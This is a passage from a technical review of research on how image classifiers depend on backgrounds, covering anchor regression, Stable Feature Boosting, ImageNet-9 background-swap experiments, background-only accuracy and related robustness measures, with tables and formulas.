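E is the average over the training data, and P_A r is the part of the error that a linear formula could predict from the source. If A only names the place, P_A r is the average error at that place. A large γ therefore penalises weights that work well in one place and badly in another. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, as γ increases above 1, the solution minimises the worst-case error over increasingly strong shifts.

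A simplified case makes the effect of γ visible. Let the target Y have variance 1. The foreground measurement is Y plus noise of variance 1. The background measurement is Y plus noise of variance 0.25, plus a shift that depends on the place and has variance 0.25 in the training data. With weight f on the foreground and g on the background, the quantity to minimise becomes

(1 − f − g)² + f² + g²(0.25 + 0.25γ)

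In this case γ has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the shift by γ. The best weights are as follows.

| γ | Foreground weight f | Background weight g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |

The background's weight shrinks gradually as the expected shift grows, and it reaches zero only if the shift could be of any size. Ignoring the background gives a mean squared error of 0.5 however large the shift is. Ordinary least squares does better until the shift has five times the variance it had in training.

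The guarantee assumes a linear system and an anchor that nothing else in the system influences. The anchor can affect the target directly, which the standard instrumental variables method rules out, but recovering the causal weights is then no longer certain. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two environments in which anchor regression fails to recover them however large γ becomes. This matters less for stable prediction than for finding causes.

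A more serious limit for photographs is that the method learns which shifts to expect from the differences between its training sources. If backgrounds in the simplified case had not varied between places, the variance of the shift would have been zero and γ would have had no effect. Likewise, if every cow in a collection stands on grass, the method cannot learn from it that cows may appear on beaches. Someone also has to choose γ, which means guessing how much larger future shifts will be. Finally, the theory covers linear formulas, so it supports the principle of reducing a background's weight gradually but does not show how to do this in a deep network.

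### Readjusting the background without new labels

Anchor regression fixes its weights before any new photographs are available. A classifier could do better by learning how backgrounds relate to labels in the new place, as the last column of the accuracy table shows. When the background suggests the right label only 10% of the time, a classifier that has learned this can treat it as evidence for the opposite label and score 94.5%. Learning this normally requires correct labels for some of the new photographs, but Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that those labels are unnecessary under certain conditions.

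They call a feature stable if it indicates the label equally well in every place, and unstable if its relation to the label changes. In a photograph, the foreground might be the stable feature and the background the unstable one. Their proof needs three assumptions:

1. The stable feature keeps the same relation to the label in the new place.
2. It is informative there, meaning that it predicts the label at least slightly better than chance.
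3. Stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. This is the assumption about errors in the worked example.

The method, Stable Feature Boosting, first uses labelled data from several places to train a predictor on the stable feature. It then calibrates this predictor, so that its 70% predictions are right 70% of the time. In the new place it takes these steps:

1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabelled photograph a provisional label, in proportion to the predicted probabilities.
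2. Train a second classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable feature.
3. Correct this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Combine its odds with those of the stable predictor.

The third step makes the method work. Call the two classes 0 and 1. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of provisional labels that are correct in each class, which one can estimate from the calibrated predictor's own probabilities. Let U be the unstable feature, Y the true label and Ŷ the provisional one. Then

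P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Suppose the provisional labels are correct 75% of the time in both classes, as they would be with the foreground in the worked example. If 70% of the beach photographs in the new place are labelled "cow", the true share is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 90%. The labelling errors made the link between beaches and cows look weaker than it is. Because these errors are unrelated to the background, they average out over many photographs, so the second classifier can be more accurate than the predictor that provided its training labels.

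The last step multiplies the odds from the two cues, as in the worked example, and divides by the odds of the class before seeing either cue. Eastwood and colleagues prove that with enough unlabelled data, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the two features, provided the second classifier learns to predict the provisional labels. A weak stable predictor is enough, but it needs more data. If it is 75% accurate in both classes, an unlabelled photograph is worth about half as much as a labelled one.

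Their first experiment used artificial data in which the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training scored 9.9% and a method that used only the stable feature scored 74.9%. Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On handwritten digits whose colours were related to the label in a way that changed, readjustment raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%.

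The gains were smaller on realistic images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Each style in turn served as the new place, and readjustment added two to three points. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well once tuned. None of these tests isolates the background of a photograph, so they give only indirect evidence of the method's value for ImageNet.

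Each assumption could fail there. The object may not provide a stable predictor, because its appearance may change along with its surroundings, as when a camera switches to infrared at night. The first assumption can also fail when objects look the same but become more or less common. A brown smudge that is a cow 60% of the time in farmland is less likely to be one in a forest where cows are rare.

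Poor calibration weakens the correction. If an overconfident predictor estimated both accuracies at 90% instead of 75%, the formula would correct the 70% in the beach example to 75% rather than 90%.

Independence fails when the background changes what the object means, as with the hand beside the toy car, or makes the object harder to see, as snow does with a white animal. Eastwood and colleagues use a counterexample to show that their proof needs some condition of this kind. Their method still scored 88.6% on artificial data built to violate independence. They suggest that the violation may have been mild in the test data, or that a weaker condition is enough, but they have not identified one.

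## How much can be predicted from the background alone

To measure how well backgrounds alone predict an image's label, experimenters hide the object and compare a classifier's accuracy with random guessing. This accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes and on whether the classifier was trained on images with hidden objects.

### A thousand classes with the objects blacked out

Zhu and colleagues blacked out the objects' bounding boxes and discarded training images with large boxes, which left 289,031 training images, less than a quarter of the full set. They tested on all 50,000 images, including those that were almost entirely black. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 14.41%, as mentioned above, and its top-five accuracy was 29.62%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

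They also trained AlexNet on whole photographs and on objects cropped from photographs using bounding boxes, then tested each network on each kind of image. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

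When each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on, the background network was a quarter as accurate as the one trained on whole photographs. This probably understates how much can be predicted from backgrounds, given the small training set, the almost black test images and the 2012 network design. The background network was more accurate on images with small objects, where more of the background was visible.

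Zhu and colleagues then looked for the patches of photographs that produced the strongest responses inside each network. In the object network, these were often specific to a class, such as a dog's face or the front of a shop. In the background network, they were patterns that many classes share, such as an outdoor scene common to jetties, viaducts and space shuttles, which narrow the choice of class but don't determine it. Accordingly, the background network's accuracy nearly tripled, to 41.65%, when Zhu and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. Merging helps any classifier, because confusing two similar classes no longer counts as an error, but accuracy on whole photographs rose less, from 58.19% to 73.16%.

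### People and networks on the same task

The merger also made it possible to test people, who cannot be expected to remember 1,000 classes. Volunteers who knew the 127 classes gave five answers for each of 256 images, spending about two minutes per image. With only the background visible, their first answer was right 18.36% of the time, compared with 41.65% for AlexNet. With only the object visible, people scored 81.25% and AlexNet 75.32%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people classify mainly by the object, while networks rely more on context.

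The gap on backgrounds is far too large to be due to chance. People's six-point lead on objects is less certain, because the margin of error is about five points either way if each percentage is based on 256 answers.

But the comparison favours the network. AlexNet had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled, blacked-out pictures, while the volunteers had only their ordinary experience. A network can also gain by favouring common classes, because its 50,000 test images contain many more of some merged classes than of others, whereas a set of 256 images that covers all 127 classes probably contains about two of each. The experiment therefore shows that backgrounds hold information that a network can learn and that people don't readily use, but not that networks use more of it than people do when the object is in view.

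### Networks that never trained on backgrounds

AlexNet was much less accurate on backgrounds when it had not been trained on them, and newer networks are not very different. *Time for a Background Check!* covered the labelled objects with white patches and tested 32 ready-made ImageNet networks. In its detailed comparison of seven of these, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.89% for ResNet-18 to 5.88% for a very large network trained on about a billion images. The networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were generally more accurate on backgrounds too.

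The selection of images lowered these scores. The researchers left out objects that covered more than 70% or less than 5% of the picture. They excluded the small ones, such as ping-pong balls, because most networks still named the correct class after the object was removed. This left out the images in which backgrounds are most predictive. Incomplete boxes raised the scores. In some pictures of ants, for example, the boxes missed some of the ants, so the "background" still showed ants.

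In *Zoom is what you need*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) masked the objects as Zhu and colleagues did and tested six ready-made networks on all 1,000 classes. From a single central view of each image, top-1 accuracy ranged from 3.66% for AlexNet to 9.72% for ViT-B/32, a newer design, with an average of 6.55%. The AlexNet score is close to the earlier 3.83%, but ResNet-18 scored 4.91%, over five times its score in the white-patch test. The selection of images, the colour of the patch and the exact copy of the network could each have contributed to that gap, so small differences between such scores mean little.

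### Nine classes and several ways to hide the object

Xiao and colleagues objected that large black rectangles introduce their own biases. To compare ways of hiding the object, they built ImageNet-9, whose nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each combines ImageNet classes that share an ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Dog" combines 116 of the original classes and "fish" only 16. The classes are this broad because too few images had bounding boxes to train a network on the original ones.

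Xiao and colleagues used only images with exactly one bounding box. They balanced the classes, giving each 5,045 training images and 450 test images, so random guessing is right 11.11% of the time. To cut objects out more closely than a box allows, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from the box and repeatedly sorts the pixels into object and background, largely by colour. They dropped images on which it failed. In the test set only, they also removed bad outlines by hand, along with background images that still showed a member of the class, such as a second dog outside the box.

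From these images they made eight versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Box painted black | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with tiled background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Silhouette painted black | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Cut out by GrabCut | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out by GrabCut | From a random image of the same class |
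| Mixed-Rand | Cut out by GrabCut | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out by GrabCut | From an image of the next class in the list |

To make a tiled version, they took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the picture entirely outside the box, repeated it until it covered the whole frame, and copied the part they needed into the box. This avoids a black rectangle but can leave visible seams and repetitions. Only-BG-B, Only-BG-T and No-FG measure how well the background predicts the label, and the mixed versions measure how much a model relies on the background.

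Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on each of these three versions and tested it on images of the same kind and on ordinary photographs.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same kind of image | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | 54.30% | 42.10% |
| Only-BG-T | 50.25% | 49.06% |
| No-FG | 70.91% | 48.94% |
| Original | 85.95% | 85.95% |

Networks trained on images without the labelled objects classified ordinary photographs into nine classes with 42% to 49% accuracy. Unlike AlexNet on 1,000 classes, a network trained on ordinary photographs also did well on backgrounds, scoring 32.94% when black boxes replaced the objects and 40.54% when tiled background did. The broad classes are one likely reason, since water is enough to suggest "fish" but not to identify which of 16 kinds.

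Off-the-shelf networks trained on all of ImageNet scored 11.9% to 20.7% on the tiled images. These networks choose among 1,000 classes, 630 of which lie outside ImageNet-9. If an answer outside the nine classes counts as an error, random guessing would score only about 4%, so even the weakest of these networks recovered some information.

### What the hole gives away

These networks may be using the hole where the object was removed rather than the scenery. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects against black gives one estimate of this effect: it scored about 23% on background-only images. A second network, trained on objects with random backgrounds, scored about 15%, perhaps because an object's size is harder to judge against varied surroundings.

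These scores are roughly 12 and 4 points above chance. The network trained on Only-BG-B scored 43 points above chance on its own kind of image, so the leak these checks detected would explain less than a third of its success. But the checks may miss part of the leak, because they use networks that learned the sizes of objects and then had to apply that knowledge to holes. A network trained on holes can learn their sizes directly. Training a classifier on black rectangles in otherwise blank pictures would give a better estimate.

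Networks trained on backgrounds reached 42% to 49% accuracy on ordinary photographs. These contain no holes, so the size of a hole cannot explain the result. But the object is visible in these photographs, and the networks may have learned something about objects from stray animals in the uncleaned training images. The network trained on tiled backgrounds scored 19.19% on objects against black, eight points above chance, so it had evidently learned a little about objects or about the scenery that GrabCut left around their edges.

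The same network scored about 50% both on the tiled test images, where the object has been removed and the hole filled, and on ordinary photographs, where the object is still present. It would be a coincidence if the different flaws in these two tests had produced nearly the same score, so most of the network's accuracy probably comes from the background.

The evidence from 1,000 classes is weaker on this point. AlexNet trained on images with the objects blacked out was 14.41% accurate on such images but only 4.26% accurate on whole photographs, even though the backgrounds were intact. The objects may have disrupted its predictions, since its training images contained hardly any. It may also have learned to use the size and position of the blacked-out rectangles, in which case some of the 14.41% came from information about the objects rather than the background.

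The same check confirms that silhouettes reveal more about the object than boxes do. The network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 26.72% on No-FG, compared with 15.33% on Only-BG-B. Janouskova and colleagues noticed a related effect in 2024 on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong links between object and setting. In many pictures, a classifier given the whole image was wrong, but separate classifiers given the object and the background with a silhouette-shaped hole were both right. They suggest that the background classifier used the hole to infer the object's position and shape. The 70.91% on No-FG therefore partly reflects recognition of outlines and should not count as a measure of the background.

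### Whether the background helps where the object fails

One way to test whether backgrounds add information is to combine an object classifier with a background classifier. Zhu and colleagues did this with a weighted sum of the two networks' scores for each class. They also included a fourth network, the hybrid, trained on cropped objects where bounding boxes existed and on whole photographs where they did not.

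| Networks combined | Top-1 accuracy, boxes given | Top-1 accuracy, boxes not given |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 60.82% | 40.71% |
| Object and background | 61.75% | 41.83% |
| Hybrid | 61.29% | 45.58% |
| Hybrid and background | 62.52% | 48.08% |
| Whole photograph | 58.19% | 58.19% |
| Hybrid and whole photograph | 65.63% | 60.36% |

Where boxes were not given, the EdgeBox algorithm proposed 100 per image. Every network except the whole-photograph network averaged its scores over these boxes. In about 81% of images, one of the 100 closely matched the true box.

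With correct boxes, adding the background network raised accuracy by only about one point. The object network was wrong on 39.18% of the images. If the background network had been as accurate on these images as it was overall (14.41%), a perfect method of choosing between the two networks would have raised accuracy by roughly 5.6 points. Either the background network was mostly right on images that the object network also got right, or adding the networks' scores is a poor way to choose between them.

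Even the one-point gain may not come from the background. Averaging several predictions (ensembling) often improves accuracy even when they all use the same cues. Janouskova and colleagues make this criticism of the results without given boxes, where each network averages over 100 proposals. Zhu and colleagues had partly anticipated it by averaging the whole-photograph network over 100 crops. Its accuracy was then 58.08%, and adding the hybrid still raised it to 60.80%. Extra views of the image therefore don't explain the gain, but combining separately trained networks could, because they make different mistakes even when given the same input. The missing control is to combine two object networks; if that also gained a point, the background would have contributed nothing.

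The tests may also understate the background's contribution. The cropped objects still had some scenery in the corners of their boxes, so the object network already received part of the information the background could add.

Janouskova and colleagues report a much larger figure second-hand. They write that Taesiri and colleagues trained separate classifiers on objects, backgrounds and whole images from a subset of ImageNet, and that the background classifier identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. Janouskova and colleagues don't say how many classes there were, what accuracy chance would give, or whether the correct class had to be the top prediction. The figure would be astonishingly high for ordinary top-1 accuracy on 1,000 classes.

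Taesiri and colleagues ran a masking experiment on pretrained networks rather than training new ones. Backgrounds could have corrected the largest share of errors for CLIP, scored against ReaL, a later relabelling of ImageNet's test images. With one view per image, CLIP was wrong on 21.38% of object-only images and right on 13.80% of background-only images. Even if every one of those successes had fallen on an image that CLIP got wrong in the object-only test, backgrounds would have recovered only 65% of the errors. The same upper limit is 47% for ViT-B/32 and 10% for AlexNet.

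Taesiri and colleagues also report much higher scores under a more generous rule. They showed a network many enlarged or shrunken views of each image and counted it as correct if any view produced the right answer. Under this rule and with the ReaL labels, ViT-B/32 correctly classified 45.23% of background-only images. The score is high partly because the network had many attempts. Their selected set for this network contained 168 views, and 168 independent random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one about 15% of the time. Choosing the right view also requires knowing the answer, so 45.23% is an upper limit for a perfect zooming method, not the accuracy of a usable classifier.

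Under this rule, a different comparison does give a share close to 75%. ViT-B/32 failed on 4.50% of object-only images but on only 1.25% of whole photographs, so restoring the background removed 72% of the failures. This may or may not be the origin of the "nearly 75%", but it compares objects with whole photographs and concerns a very small group of images. Taesiri and colleagues infer that only 3.25% of images required the background. That estimate is also uncertain, because they selected the views for their success on whole photographs, which puts object-only images at a disadvantage, and because allowing so many attempts could hide cases in which a normal classifier would need the background.

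### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy on backgrounds can be turned into a minimum for their predictive value with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For N equally common classes and a classifier with error rate e,

I(Y;B) ≥ log₂N − h(e) − e·log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. With 1,000 classes and 14.41% accuracy, the minimum is 0.84 bits out of a possible 10. The same calculation for AlexNet on whole photographs gives 4.8 bits. For the nine classes of ImageNet-9, with tiled backgrounds and 50.25% accuracy, it gives 0.68 bits out of 3.2. These minimums count the hole as part of the background, so a leak would lower the share that belongs to the scenery.

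The inequality constrains the added value much less tightly. The background cannot add more than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the object. AlexNet's 60.82% accuracy on cropped objects limits that uncertainty to 4.9 bits, so the added value could be anywhere from zero to 4.9 bits. The range is this wide because a network's mistake on a cropped object has two possible causes. The object may be too blurred or hidden for anyone to identify, so that the background can supply missing information. The network may also be too weak to recognise a clear object, and a better network would then make the background unnecessary.

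Janouskova and colleagues (2025) tested ConvNeXt, a newer and more accurate network than AlexNet, on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. It scored 82.35% on whole photographs and 82.23% on objects that a detector had located and cropped. Combining both predictions gave 83.38%, though they attribute part of that gain to ensembling. SigLIP2, which matches images to captions, lost more from cropping, falling from 82.12% to 77.15%. Some of that loss probably came from badly placed crops rather than the missing background.

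## Whether classifiers need the background or rely on it too much

To test how classifiers use backgrounds, experimenters keep the object in view and change its surroundings. Accuracy nearly always falls. The classifier may have lost a helpful background, the new background may have misled it, or the editing may have damaged the picture. Published figures differ widely, partly because they combine these causes in different ways.

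### The BG-gap

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance with the BG-gap, a network's accuracy on own-class backgrounds (Mixed-Same) minus its accuracy on random ones (Mixed-Rand).

The BG-gap is the difference in accuracy between images with own-class backgrounds and images with random ones (Mixed-Rand). Comparing Mixed-Rand with untouched photographs instead would count damage from the cutting as an effect of the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 scored 85.95% on untouched photographs, 73.80% on own-class backgrounds and 53.58% on random ones. The BG-gap is therefore 20 points, while the full drop from untouched photographs is 32. The other 12 points were lost even though the new background still suggested the right class.

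The control is imperfect and could either understate or overstate reliance on the background. A background from the object's own class can suit it less well than the original did, as when an eagle cut from the sky is pasted onto a duck pond, so some of those 12 points may reflect real reliance. The seam around a fish also probably shows less against other water than against a savanna, so the comparison may not completely cancel the damage from editing.

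Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Five networks trained on only the nine broad classes, using about four times as many images as ImageNet-9 contains, had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Two designs appear in both groups:

| Network | Classes in training | Own-class background | Random background | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
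| ResNet-50 | 9 | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9 | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that training on all of ImageNet makes networks less dependent on backgrounds, but the table supports a narrower claim. The two ResNet-50s are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, so the 1,000-class network handles a wrong background no better than the nine-class network. The gap between its accuracy on own-class and random backgrounds is smaller because it does worse on own-class backgrounds. Both networks score about 96% on untouched photographs, but pasting an object onto a matching background lowers the 1,000-class network's accuracy by 14 points and the nine-class network's by only 6. The 1,000-class network may be more sensitive to the editing, or it may depend on details of the original scene that another scene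 from the same broad class lacks.

Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference between the groups. They first suspected that distinguishing similar classes, such as dog breeds, forces a network to look at the object. To test this, they trained networks to sort the same photographs from 144 ImageNet classes, 16 from each broad class, into anything from 9 to 144 categories. The gap was 13.3 points with the finest division, only 2.3 points smaller than with the coarsest. They then varied the number of training images from a quarter of ImageNet-9 to four times its size, which raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. Training networks to resist tiny changes to pixels did not help either. They suggested that images from the other ImageNet classes might be responsible, but did not test this.

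Among the 1,000-class networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally more accurate on every version of ImageNet-9, including backgrounds alone. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy increased faster on objects with random backgrounds than on backgrounds alone, and the BG-gap tended to shrink. The least accurate network scored 67.9% on ImageNet and had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate scored 80.0% and had a gap of 7.8. The relationship is loose, though, since EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 differ by less than half a point on ImageNet but have gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

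More recent networks still have sizeable gaps. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. All three had the same design and learned from the same 92 million captioned images, but with different training objectives. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on its output, using ordinary photographs of the nine classes.

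| Training objective | Untouched | Own-class background | Random background | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues describe their own method, LeVLJEPA, as the least sensitive to backgrounds because its accuracy falls least from its level on the untouched photographs. SigLIP does slightly better on the BG-gap. The test has only 4,050 objects, so differences of a point or less are too small to rank the three. All three lose only slightly less accuracy than the nine-class ResNet-50 of 2020, which was about as accurate on untouched photographs.

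Even an ideal classifier would have a gap, so the size of these gaps is not enough to show whether networks rely too much on backgrounds. That depends on which objects they misidentify and why.

### Do a third of images require the background?

Xiao and colleagues also sorted each image by whether a network correctly classified the whole photograph, the object on a random background, and the background alone with the object tiled over.

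| Category | Whole photograph | Object on random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Same result as for the object | Same result as for the photograph | Either |

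The first two categories together held about 35% of the images for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard networks "require" backgrounds to classify these images correctly. Only about 3% of images fell into the "background fools" category, where the network gave the whole photograph the same wrong label as the background alone but recognised the object once the background changed. Backgrounds therefore seem to help this network far more often than they harm it on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

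The 3% figure is fairly safe, but the 35% figure is too high as an estimate of how often the network needs the original background. It includes images that the network got wrong because of the cutting or because the random background suggested another class, and neither kind of error shows such a need. The simple comparison of accuracy on untouched photographs and on random backgrounds has the same flaw, since the 32% drop it measures is the 35% minus the 3%.

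Objects on plain black provide a check, since black suggests no particular scene.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Untouched | Own-class background | Black | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 85.95% | 73.80% | 63.23% | 53.58% |
| About four times as many images | 96.32% | 89.90% | 84.12% | 75.60% |

The first network's accuracy drops by 23 points when the background is black, compared with 32 when it is random scenery. With more training images, the drop on black backgrounds is only 12 points. Much of the 35% thus reflects a network that had seen few images and had not learned the objects well. Even 12 points may overstate how much the network needs the background, because a cut-out on black looks unlike anything in the training set. Janouskova and colleagues found that ConvNeXt lost only about a tenth of a point when it saw enlarged rectangular crops of the objects, which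 kept some scenery in their corners. The two results are compatible if that narrow strip of surroundings is enough, or if most of the 12-point drop comes from cutting out the objects.

The two networks lost a further 10 and 9 points when the objects were moved from black to random backgrounds. The lack of a helpful background cannot explain this loss, since black doesn't help either. The networks classified these objects correctly on black but not in the wrong scene, which is evidence that they rely too much on backgrounds if the objects were clear. This evidence isn't conclusive, because real scenery can hide an object's outline, and even an ideal classifier would sometimes misclassify a blurred object because of the scenery when it would otherwise have guessed correctly.

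Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, found the same kind of harm by comparing backgrounds with plain grey. Li took eight kinds of animals and vehicles from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and pasted each onto eight kinds of background. The classifiers had to choose among the eight objects. Averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on grey, 44 points lower on grass and 4 points lower on clouds. Cats lost 24 points on grass, while dogs lost at most 2 on any background. None of the 64 pairings of object and background beat grey by more than about one point. Backgrounds might still help in real scenes, because Li used patches of uniform material, such as sky or concrete, which lack a real scene's arrangement.

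Replacing a background with an abstract pattern also removes helpful scenery without adding misleading scenery. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs with abstract images or real scenes and tested 13 classifiers. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points on abstract backgrounds and by 10 to 25 on real ones, and every classifier lost more on the real scenes. They had no own-class version, so all of these drops include editing damage. However, they rated each class for the quality of its cut-outs. ConvNeXt-L, the most accurate classifier, lost 9.5 points on real scenes over all classes but 4.9 over the top-rated classes. Part of that difference may come from the objects themselves, since the rating also depended on their size and distinctiveness.

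The averages also hide large differences between classes. Mean accuracy on rugby balls fell from 95.6% with the original backgrounds to 15.4% on real scenes, and on basketballs from 96.4% to 21.9%. Classifiers evidently rely mostly on players and courts to recognize these balls, although the cutouts may also be incomplete where hands covered the ball. Accuracy rose for some other classes, such as hooks, which went from 35.9% to 44.7% on real scenes and 67.3% on abstract ones. This is probably because photographs of hooks often contain other objects that have their own ImageNet classes, and removing those objects leaves one plausible answer. For such classes, the original background hinders recognition, at least as ImageNet scores it.

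### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

Random backgrounds show the average effect. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst case, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's.

This is often quoted as if networks failed on 87.5% of images, but it counts an object as vulnerable if a single background out of many succeeds. The test set has 450 images per class. If every background from the other eight classes was a candidate, each object had to survive 3,600 attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeded independently with probability p. The share of vulnerable objects would be

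1 − (1 − p)³⁶⁰⁰

which reaches 87.5% when p is only about 0.06%. A network could therefore be almost perfectly reliable on random backgrounds and still produce this figure.

In the results for insects, the errors come from a few very powerful backgrounds and a large group of susceptible objects, not from rare accidents spread over thousands of independent attempts. Xiao and colleagues pasted other objects onto backgrounds taken from insect photographs. The most effective background made a nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the objects as insects, and 66.55% were misclassified this way on at least one background. Most of the other backgrounds rarely caused this error. Such concentrated errors are more worrying than rare accidents, because someone who wanted to fool the network would not need to tailor a background to each object.

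Backgrounds found this way depend on the network used for the search. To test whether the difficulty carries over to other networks, Li matched eight object classes with eight backgrounds, one to each class. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible assignments, then tested other classifiers on new photographs. To control for the effects of editing, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than eight. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one.

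A fixed rule thus lowers unfamiliar classifiers' accuracy by 6.6 points, far less than the worst case for each image would imply. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the loss. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest assignment of the rest lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Some damaging backgrounds are common, since buildings appear in 37% of COCO's aeroplane photographs. The sea is rarer with trucks, appearing in only 2% of their photographs.

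A wrong answer after a background swap also may not be the new background's class. *DECAF* (You, 2026) separates two outcomes in an audit of 72 networks on ImageNet-9. In a disruption, a network that was right on an own-class background either changes its answer on a random one or lowers the probability it gives the correct class by at least 20 percentage points. In a switch, its answer changes from the object's class to the new background's class. A switch suggests that the network took the new background as evidence for another label, while a disruption alone might only mean that it could no longer make out the object. The BG-gap does not separate the two, since it counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one the same way. It also misses disruptions that lower the probability of the correct class but leave the answer right.

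You's method starts with two blurred pictures that share an object but differ in background, and gradually reveals both. At each stage it records the difference between the network's scores for the two pictures, then sorts these differences by whether they agree with the final difference, oppose it or occur where the final difference is negligible. In 96.4% of 8,289 comparisons between cases with almost equal total differences, the largest of the three parts matched a behaviour that the network showed. The total alone did so in 35.0%, about what guessing among three would give. For spotting disruptions, however, comparing the finished pictures worked slightly better than the new method. The totals also depended on the procedure, since revealing the pictures region by region instead of all at once raised them by nearly 80%. Reliance scores from partly hidden pictures are therefore hard to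 compare across studies.

### How similar the new background is

Own-class and random backgrounds are two points on a scale. Bersch and colleagues tried to cover the rest of the scale with ImageNet-OOC1k, which combines their 1,137 object-free scenes with 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They tested 35 networks of several designs.

They first tested objects and scenes separately. On the scenes alone, six representative networks identified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. Ready-made networks scored only 1% to 10% on pictures with masked objects, probably because painted-in scenery looks more natural than a hole and because some of the six networks are stronger. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, nearly nine times the share expected by chance. Some of the other wrong answers described the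 scene, such as "seashore" for a coast.

The networks scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects placed on black, white or random noise than on the original photographs. The three backgrounds gave similar results, so the loss isn't specific to black. The better-trained ResNet-50 lost a similar 12 points on black, although Bersch and colleagues used all 1,000 classes and much more careful outlines. Both figures include any loss caused by cutting out the objects.

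To grade the mismatch between object and scene, they needed a distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class and multiplies it by the features of the image to produce that class's score. If u_i and u_j are the lists for classes i and j, their distance is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The distance between two classes is small when their lists point in similar directions. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they ranked all 1,000 classes by their distance from the object originally in it. They then pasted objects from across these rankings into 260 scenes, making 953,862 pictures.

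Every network became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the 25 nearest and the 25 farthest classes, with an average drop of 14.46. The small size of the objects probably enlarges the effect, since their bounding boxes covered about 20% of the picture on average, compared with 36% in ImageNet.

Only part of the decline comes from the mismatch. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and found that none varied much with distance. But some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and the harder ones may occur more often at large distances. After the researchers allowed for placement, size and the average difficulty of each scene and cut-out, the decline shrank from 14.46 to 9.93 points but remained statistically clear for all 35 networks. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, also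 allowing for visible seams made almost no further difference.

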